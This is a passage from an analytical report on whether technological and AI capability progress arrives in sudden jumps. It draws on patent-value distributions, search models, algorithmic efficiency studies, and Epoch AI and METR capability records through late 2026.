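| Venture capital investments (two samples) | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| Technology firms after flotation | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
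| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The tail exponent α is the tail index that the Hill estimator measures, and a lower value means a heavier tail. The estimates here come from fitting a power law (Pareto distribution) to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample. They are rough. With the standard error commonly approximated as α√(2/n), where n is the number of cases in the tail, α is 0.87 ± 0.14 for the German inventions and 1.36 ± 0.47 for the later drugs.

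Stock prices provide a much larger sample. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) valued 1.8 million American patents by how much the owner's share price moved in the three days from the patent's issue. They subtracted the market's overall return, filtered out an estimate of the remaining noise, and multiplied the result by the firm's market value. In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million, the mean was $10.4 million, and one patent in a hundred was worth more than $121 million.

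### Lognormal or power law

A value is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. One would expect this if many independent influences multiply together. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, found university royalties, drug profits and startup returns closer to lognormal than to a power law. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, reached the same conclusion about the German patents. But Sanditov (2005), in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, reports that Silverberg and Verspagen applied extreme-value theory to several data sets and found that a power law fits the tail better, provided that the analyst chooses the right starting point for the tail.

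The choice between a lognormal distribution and a power law matters because only the power law can have an infinite mean or variance. Its variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and its mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. When the mean is infinite, the sample average keeps growing with the size of the sample, because larger samples contain larger extreme values. At the German estimate of 0.87, the typical average over 10,000 inventions would be about twice the average over 100. At the American estimate of 0.43, it would be about 450 times as large.

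Under a lognormal distribution the average does converge, though perhaps very slowly. If the logarithm of value has standard deviation σ, the top tenth of inventions account for a share Φ(σ − 1.28) of total value, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A share of 88% implies that σ is about 2.5. The standard deviation of value is then about 20 times the mean, so even an average over 10,000 inventions has a standard error of about 20% of the mean. An investor with a few hundred patents could hardly tell this distribution from one with an infinite mean. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) accordingly warn in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that even a large portfolio of projects leaves substantial risk.

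The two distributions are hard to tell apart because a broad lognormal looks like a power law over any limited range. With σ at 2.5, the lognormal's local tail exponent is about 0.7 at the cutoff for the most valuable 10% of inventions, 1.1 for the top 1% and 1.3 for the top 0.1%. A sample of 772 contains, on average, fewer than one invention in the top 0.1%. Scherer and colleagues simulated 100 companies that grew for ten years by random monthly percentages drawn from a normal distribution, which makes their final values roughly lognormal. The top 25 had a fitted exponent of 1.00, at the border of an infinite mean, although the true mean was finite. The low exponents in the table are therefore weak evidence that the average value of inventions is unstable.

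The patent values estimated from stock prices look lognormal above the median. The percentiles that Kogan and colleagues published for that range, up to the 99th, all imply a σ between 1.5 and 1.6. But these percentiles are weak evidence about the most extreme values, and the estimation method influences the shape of the distribution, as the next part explains.

### Valuable inventions need not be large improvements

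Suppose an invention lowers the cost of a product by g in logarithms, and buyers currently spend S a year on it. If they keep buying the same quantity, the invention saves

S × (1 − e^(−g))

a year. Halving a cost on which people spend $10 million saves $5 million. Lowering a cost by 1% saves $1 billion if people spend $100 billion on it. The second invention is 200 times as valuable, but its log change is 0.01 and the first one's is 0.69.

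The expression in brackets can't exceed 1, so for inventions of this kind the heavy tail in value has to come from S, the market size. The formula also understates the largest technical leaps, because a 99% cost reduction saves only a tenth more than a 90% reduction, although its log change is twice as large. The argument weakens when a lower price creates a new market, as it did for computers, because the value can then far exceed what people used to spend.

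Both large studies support the importance of market size. Kogan and colleagues estimate that a median patent raised its owner's share price by 0.27% and that one in a hundred raised it by more than 1.07%, about four times as much. In dollars, the 99th percentile is 38 times the median, because some owners are far larger than others. Citations, technology class and year explained 21% of the variance in log patent value, and adding the owner's market value raised this to 71%. Some of this is built into the method, which multiplies by the owner's market value, divides the gain equally among patents issued to a firm on the same day, and treats almost all share-price movement as noise, so the dollar values are a poor guide to how much the inventions differ technically.

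Scherer and colleagues simulated how firms compete to profit from an innovation. Their model includes the size of the opportunity, the number of rivals, the order in which they enter, price competition and obsolescence, but has no separate variable for technical improvement. When they drew opportunity sizes from a nearly uniform distribution, the best tenth of innovations earned 23–27% of the profits. When they drew them from a skewed distribution based on the sizes of American manufacturing industries, the share reached 55% in one run. The size of the opportunity was by far the best predictor of profit. None of these twenty runs produced as much inequality as the patent data, so differences between industries probably don't fully explain that inequality.

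Much of the inequality also develops after the invention. Among 53 technology companies that had gone public, the tail exponent of the top quarter fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, as some firms prospered and others stagnated. Sanditov suggests that patents follow a similar process, with each use of an invention directing more research towards it and making further uses more likely. An invention can become very valuable this way over twenty years without any single year of unusual progress.

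Citation counts avoid the problem of market size, but they don't measure performance either. In 2001, IBM patented a system for reserving an airline toilet. IBM later let the patent lapse, although its 21 citations put it in the top fifth of that year's patents.

### What happens when inventions add up

Many inventions may contribute to the same year's progress, and their log changes add together. Even if individual changes have heavy tails, their total approaches a normal distribution as the number of inventions grows, provided the changes are independent and have finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the total does not become normal, because the largest change remains comparable to the fluctuations of all the others combined.

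Suppose the natural logarithm of a technology's cost falls by an average of 0.10 a year through 100 independent inventions, which contribute 0.001 each on average. A ten-year jump, meaning ten years of average progress in one year, requires a fall of 1.0. If a single invention causes the jump, the others will still contribute about 0.1, so that invention has to contribute about 0.9, which is a 59% fall in cost.

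First, if the contributions are lognormal with σ = 1, the year's total has a standard deviation of 0.013 and is fairly close to normal. A contribution of 0.9 is 7.3 standard deviations above the average on the logarithmic scale. The chance that any of the 100 inventions is that large is about 1 in 70 billion a year.

Now let the contributions follow a power law with α = 1.5, which has a finite mean but an infinite variance. To keep the mean at 0.001, the smallest contribution must be 0.00033. The chance that one of the 100 reaches 0.9 is

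100 × (0.00033/0.9)^1.5,

or about 1 in 1,400 a year. If 10,000 inventions shared the same total progress instead, the standard deviation in the lognormal case would shrink to 0.0013 and a ten-year jump would be out of the question. In the power-law case a hundred times as many inventions would make the jump only ten times rarer, at 1 in 14,000.

Progress can still be uneven when the variance is finite. With σ at 1.5, about the spread of the patent values, a single lognormal contribution has an excess kurtosis of about 10,000. Adding contributions together divides this by their number, so the sum of 100 contributions would still have an excess kurtosis of about 100, and it would take about 10,000 inventions a year to bring it down to 1. A small field with a few dozen important inventions a year could therefore have very heavy-tailed progress whether the individual gains are lognormal or follow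 a power law.

### Progress as the best draw so far

In a model that adds up the contributions of inventions, every invention helps. Search models, including the component model of McNerney and colleagues, instead treat each attempt as a random draw that counts only if it beats the best so far. The economist John Muth used such a model in 1986 to explain why costs fall with experience, and Samuel Kortum used one in 1997 to explain economic growth.

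How much a new record gains depends on the tail of the distribution. If the draws are exponential with mean b, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/b). Given that a draw beats the record x, the chance that it does so by more than s is

e^(−(x+s)/b) / e^(−x/b) = e^(−s/b).

The record x cancels out, so the average gain is b however good the technology already is. If the draws instead follow a power law with exponent α, the chance that a new record is more than k times the old one is k^(−α), and the average gain is x/(α−1), which is proportional to the old record.

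| Current record | Exponential (b = 1): average gain | Chance of at least doubling | Power law (α = 3): average gain | Chance of at least doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 7 | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 in 150 | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 22,000 | 50% | 1 in 8 |

Each column shows the outcome when a new record is set. As in the component model, records become rarer over time, so steady growth requires more and more attempts. Under a power law, the record after n attempts is roughly proportional to n^(1/α), so if the number of attempts grows at rate g a year, performance grows at g/α a year. Kortum's model needs this power-law tail because exponential draws give a record of about b·log n, which grows far too slowly to sustain steady growth from the same increase in attempts.

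Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that performance can grow exponentially even when the draws have a thin tail. New ideas are often combinations of existing ones, and N ingredients have 2^N possible combinations. The best of these has a value of about b·N·log 2, so if N grows exponentially, performance does too.

The two versions can thus produce the same average growth but very different jumps. In the power-law version, the probability that a given year brings an N-year jump (N now being the number of years) works out at

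(e^g − 1) / (e^g − 1 + e^(Ng)).

The exponent α has dropped out because a heavier tail makes records larger but raises the average rate of progress by the same factor, and an N-year jump is measured against that average. The probability of a jump depends instead on how fast the search expands. A ten-year jump has a probability of 1 in 44 a year if g is 0.25, 1 in 230 if g is 0.5 and about 1 in 13,000 if g is 1.

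Jones's version is much smoother. Suppose there are 100 ingredients and their number grows by 3% a year. The chance of a ten-year jump (here, a 35% improvement) is about 1 in 4 billion. A power-law search with α = 3 and attempts growing at 9% a year would also improve by 3% a year, but its chance of a ten-year jump is 1 in 27. A long record of steady average growth fits either model, so we can't tell from it which kind of tail the underlying ideas have.

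In the power-law version of the search models, a record that beats its predecessor by a factor of ten makes each later attempt 10^α times less likely to set a new one. Progress then stalls until the growing number of attempts makes up for the lower odds, and in the long run performance returns to the trend it would have followed anyway. A random walk does not return to trend, so its better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's tests are some evidence against the simplest search models. At a horizon of a few years, however, the two would look much alike.

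### How large single algorithmic advances have been

Algorithms offer a more direct test because researchers can measure how much each invention improves performance without relying on prices or profits. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem exactly. They counted an advance only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem.

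About half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth improvement of computer hardware. For the maximum subarray problem, which is used in genetics, one algorithm was a million times faster than brute force on a million items.

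The rule for counting advances partly explains why the steps look so large. The data exclude improvements that don't change how an algorithm scales, such as a programmer making it 30% faster. The size of a step also depends on how much data the user has. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n·log₂n makes the work about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. If a user switched methods at a thousand items and their data then grew slowly to a million, they would get a hundredfold jump at first and a growing advantage afterwards.

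The language-model training contest described earlier shows much smaller advances. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 7.8. The nine log improvements range from 0.05 to 0.38, with an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.12. They vary less than exponentially distributed steps, whose standard deviation would equal their average. The largest improvement, which combined several changes to the model's architecture, accounts for 22% of the total gain. Nine steps are too few to rule out a heavy tail, but they show no sign of one.

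Later steps in the contest were smaller still. According to *Aster* (2026), the record had fallen to 96.8 seconds when Aster, an automated research system, cut it by 1.6 seconds. Two earlier AI systems had improved it by 0.9% and 1.3%. If the search had followed a power law, the proportional gain would have stayed the same on average. The decline fits a thin-tailed or bounded distribution better, though contestants may also have become more willing to submit small gains as large ones ran out.

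### Large inventions that arrive gradually

AI training as a whole looks more concentrated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions made language model training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to reach a given performance. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain for the period at a factor of 22,000.

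The team first removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over the older type of model, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Adding up the log gains of inventions measured one at a time will therefore overstate their combined effect.

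Next, they trained models of different sizes and found that the largest gain depended on scale. It came from replacing LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, with Transformers, which process all the words of a passage together. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the weakest performance level they compared and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. They then extrapolated to the amount of computation used in 2023.

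| Source of gain | Factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

One invention, the Transformer, thus accounts for nearly three-quarters of the log gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. The factors are uncertain because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude of computation. They also did not test every innovation, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Many small improvements could account for part of that gap and so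 reduce the Transformer's share.

But a dominant invention doesn't have to produce a jump. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, developers gained more from it each year as they used more computation. If computation kept growing at its historical rate, the efficiency of a fixed Transformer design would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer of the same size. A single discovery can therefore look like years of smooth exponential progress in the data. Analysts can't infer many small inventions from a smooth curve, or a jump in performance from a valuable patent.

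*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this dependence on scale into a simple model. The usual assumption is that capability C equals the quality of algorithms A multiplied by training computation T, so a tenfold leap in A immediately makes C ten times as large. In the paper's extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. If A suddenly rises to 1,000, C stays at 10,000 because there isn't enough computation to exploit the better algorithms. As T then rises from 100 to 1,000, C grows with the square of T and reaches a million. The leap in algorithms produces a period of faster growth instead of a jump. If T were already 1,000 when A was 100, the same leap would raise capability tenfold at once. So whether a breakthrough makes performance jump depends partly on whether developers already have the means to use it. The paper also notes that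 researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a shortage of computation might lead them to different discoveries.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a smaller part of progress to shared inventions. It estimates that algorithmic advances available to all developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over its sample period, while the computation used at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from shared advances is less than a quarter of the growth in computation. This estimate is compatible with the factor of 3,360 reported by Gundlach and colleagues, who measured progress starting from LSTMs and over a different period.

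Differences between developers were larger. The computation needed to reach a given capability varied by a factor of up to 61 depending on the developer's own methods. One of the least efficient developers could therefore make a large jump by learning what its best rival already knew, and its performance record would look the same as if it had made a great discovery.

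## What AI capability records show about jumps

The cost databases contain no AI models, but two measures now cover several years of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single score. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Progress on both measures sped up in 2024. Even so, the largest step from one record-setting model to the next on the ECI equalled only about a year of progress at the rate before the speed-up.

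### How the two measures work

A single benchmark can't track AI for long, because the best models soon score close to 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by fitting one equation to all models and benchmarks at once:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Two models can receive comparable ECI scores without being tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

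The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. New results change the whole fit, so even old models' scores can shift slightly.

METR times people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)),

where t is the time people took and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. This is the ECI equation with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, except that METR measures difficulty with a clock while Epoch AI infers it from the scores. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

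### Scales without a natural unit

A gain of ten ECI points has no fixed meaning outside the index, whereas halving a cost means the same thing at $100 as at $1. Measuring jumps in years of progress, by dividing each jump by the yearly trend, partly solves this problem because doubling every score would leave the ratio unchanged. But the ratio would change if the scale were stretched in some places and squeezed in others.

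An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that no measure of AI capability shows how far apart models are, though test scores can rank them. Similarly, if one student gets six of ten questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better.

How large a jump in AI time horizons appears depends on the scale used. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, has one of 719. In minutes, this gain is larger than all earlier progress combined, and it equals nearly ten years of progress at the average rate since GPT-2 in 2019, about 43 minutes a year. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

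The essay argues that the logarithmic version is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A doctoral student in mathematics might quickly solve a problem that would take an amateur weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. Logarithms also remove one source of error. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If METR had timed every task with people that fast, all horizons would be about a tenth as long, but the changes in their logarithms would be the same.

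The spacing of ECI scores depends on the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. A straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fits the benchmark data about equally well, so the data don't determine the spacing. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but the essay treats this as true only by stipulation. Both views are compatible with the broad trend, since another reasonable curve would mostly change the relative sizes of small steps.

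### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure.

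| Curve | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | Constant, or with one change of rate if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented linear | Rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
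| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Separating them from other models allows for both a one-off jump and a new slope. This treats their introduction as a structural break timed by a known change of method, like the switch to new machines in DNA sequencing.

The researchers compared the curves by hindcasting, refitting them after each new observation. The earliest hindcasts started in January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI. The researchers measured errors for the next release and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand to use the six-month error as the main test. They also removed single models or blocks of data to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

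Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Several of the accelerating curves forecast nearly as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore strong evidence against a constant rate but much weaker evidence for a sudden change. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of data on information technology. The split also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2025 would have known which models were reasoning models but not that this distinction would matter more than others. Epoch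 AI also notes that developers changed several things within a few months, including the amount of computation that models use when answering and the amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) they receive.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. WeirdML, which tests models under conditions that developers have not focused on, has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in its trend could easily have gone undetected.

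### Whether the tests caused the acceleration

The y-axis essay suggests that the measures may have produced the break. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, and they focused on the mathematics, coding and multi-step problems that reasoning models excel at. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look faster once models are scored on the newer tests.

METR's tasks are similarly divided. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project needs ten actions in a row to succeed, a model whose success rate rises from 90% to 95% on each action goes from 35% to 60% on the project. In log-odds, the scale that both equations use, the gain is 0.75 on the single action and 1.02 on the project. The same improvement therefore produces a gain over a third larger on the long task, and METR's trend does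 bend upwards near the point where models finish the short tasks.

The author estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Even if this factor affected the trend in full, it would raise a rate of 6.4 ECI points a year to only 9.6, short of the 14 that Epoch AI measured. Without a correction that Epoch AI applies to the slopes, the factor is about 2, which would explain most of the increase. But the ECI equation is designed to allow for differences in sharpness, so the effect on the trend is probably much smaller than the full factor. The artefact may well have exaggerated the acceleration, but it would have to be very large to account for all of it. The author calls the evidence far from conclusive, because genuinely faster progress would fit it too.

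### The steps between record models

Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best non-reasoning models by 6. The next table lists every new record since then. The fourth column shows each step divided by the reasoning models' trend of 14 points a year.

| Record model | ECI (90% range) | Step | Months of progress | Months since last record |
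|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, Sept 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 6.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| o1, Dec 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| o3, Apr 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Oct 2025 | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
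| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Feb 2026 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Apr 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

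The first step, which starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, was the largest. It equaled roughly a year of progress at the earlier rate of about 6 points a year.

Only the first two steps are clearly larger than the measurement error. In every later pair, the two models' 90% ranges overlap. The later steps may still be real, because models share many benchmarks and some errors cancel when two models are compared. But the differences among the smaller steps are mostly too small to interpret.

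After September 2024, the record stayed close to a straight line. The 13 models in this period have a standard deviation of 1.2 points around Epoch AI's trend, or about one month of progress, and none is more than 2.2 points from it. On this evidence, a steady trend with ordinary noise describes the reasoning era well.

The deviations also follow a different pattern from those in technology costs. A model that gained more than the trend was usually followed by one that gained less. The correlation between successive deviations in gains is −0.57, compared with roughly zero for a random walk and −0.5 if the records deviate independently from a fixed trend. This estimate uses only 12 deviations and has a standard error of about 0.3. Measurement error would produce the same pattern, since overestimating one record makes the gain to it look larger and the next gain look smaller.

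The steps after o1-mini show no sign of a heavy tail. The 12 steps average 2.2 points, and the largest is 6.0. If they followed an exponential distribution with that mean, the largest would be about 6.7 on average. However, 12 steps are far too few to rule out a rare, much larger one.

The break in September 2024 is easier to see. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the reasoning line was 18 points above an extension of the old one. About three-quarters of that gap came from the steeper slope, and the rest from the initial jump.

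The same period can look far more dramatic in yearly data. The record rose by 0.3 points in the year from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and by 16.2 points in the following year. That second year was a 2.5-year jump when measured against the old trend line, but a 50-year jump when measured against the year before. The 0.3-point baseline is meaningless because GPT-4's 90% range is more than nine points wide, but an analyst who used only yearly records could easily adopt it.

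### How releases distort the steps

A cost series has a figure for every year, whereas an AI capability record gains a data point only when a developer chooses to release a model. The same research progress appears as one large step if the developer releases only the finished model, or as ten small steps if it releases ten intermediate versions.

Dividing each step by the time since the last record doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's o3 came 16 days after Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and improved on it at a rate of 55 points a year. The next record, o3-pro, came eight weeks later and improved at a rate of 3 points a year. Neither rate reveals much about the speed of research. Epoch AI therefore repeated its April analysis with daily values, either carrying the latest record forward or drawing straight lines between records. Both methods led to the same broad conclusions as before.

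Keeping only records also biases the scores upwards, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score overestimates its ability. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points. If two models are equally good and have independent errors of that size, the higher score will be an overestimate by 1.1 points on average, or about a month of progress. A series of records also leaves out weak releases, so it can't show setbacks.

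Developers also have some capabilities before a public index can record them. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A release after a long delay can look like a jump to everyone outside the company.

### The Mythos departure

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is the best-documented recent departure from a trend. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which combines public and internal benchmarks (see the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). After two years of steady improvement, the index rose about as much in three months with Mythos as it had previously risen in six. Over the next two months, Anthropic developed it into Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and progress returned to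 roughly its earlier rate.

Wiblin thinks the model's size may explain the jump. Mythos was reportedly about five times as large as Anthropic's previous Opus models, and larger models generally perform better. If so, the jump was a level shift, and another could follow whenever a developer trains a much larger model. One later observation weakly supports this, since a permanent doubling of the rate would probably have produced a larger gain in those two months.

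In its June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding such flaws was less clear. Mythos's lead was smaller on Anthropic's ECI because a general index averages a large gain in one skill with ordinary progress in others.

The Mythos jump hardly appears in the public record. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. That gain equals four months of progress. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, already held the overall record, and Fable 5 raised it by only 0.8 points, which was among the industry's smallest steps.

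### The latest models and the pace since October 2025

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in early September 2026, scored 166 on the ECI. That was far above the score of about 145 projected from the older, non-reasoning trend, but only 0.7 points above the reasoning trend. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Scores can also move without any change in the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 in the data of 1 September, but Lee gives it 162.

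*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the index. That puts them about 20 points or more above the extended non-reasoning line, but they would need much higher scores to signal another break. When Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, the reasoning trend stood at about 168, with a 90% prediction range of 164 to 174. A new record within that range would be ordinary.

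METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) nevertheless found evidence of a second acceleration, with capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic's progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled.

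Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check up to June 2026.

| Period | Anthropic's best model, points a year | Best model from any developer, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 | 18.0 |

Anthropic's public models improved 1.7 times as fast in the second period as in the first, while the overall record rose 1.2 times as fast. Part of Anthropic's gain was catching up, since it began the second period 3 points behind the leader and ended it holding the record.

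The change in growth rate depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. If the reasoning era is divided at GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 14.8 points a year before that date and 14.9 after it. If it is divided at GPT-5 Pro, two months later, the rates are 12.8 and 18.2. The public scores alone are therefore weak evidence of a second break. METR had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

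### METR's November 2026 estimate

Time horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. Wiblin notes that by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale. When a model completes nearly every task, its horizon depends on very few failures, so a small change in the data can look like a jump. The fit can also give odd results in the middle of the range. The y-axis essay reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would make the fitted curve steeper and lower the model's measured horizon by about 25%, equivalent to 1.7 months of progress.

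METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with eightfold at a doubling time of four months and about threefold at seven. The logarithmic growth rate rose 75% when the doubling time fell from seven months to four, but only 11% from four to 3.6. The new tasks could account for a difference that small, so the estimate mainly confirms that the faster pace has continued.

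### Leaps on single tests

Individual benchmarks show much larger jumps. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and Fable 5 scored 88%. Between those two models, Anthropic's ECI score rose by 12.5 points in just over six months, a gain that would take about 11 months at the trend rate.

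The logistic curve makes such a rise look more abrupt than the underlying gain in capability. If a score rises from 10% to 88% as capability increases by 12.5 points, a steady capability gain of 14 points a year adds about 10 percentage points a month to the score in the middle of the range but only 3 or 4 near the bottom. Scores can therefore seem to stall, jump and stall again while capability improves at a constant rate.

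How researchers run a test can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and at its launch none of the leading models its makers tested reached 1%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and that the same model scored 99.9%, 37 percentage points higher, with an OpenAI adapter that kept its hidden reasoning between calls.

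Models have not yet made such a leap on some of METR's newer tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A count of useful designs can't show whether the failed ones are getting better, so the first successes could look sudden even if the designs had been improving gradually.

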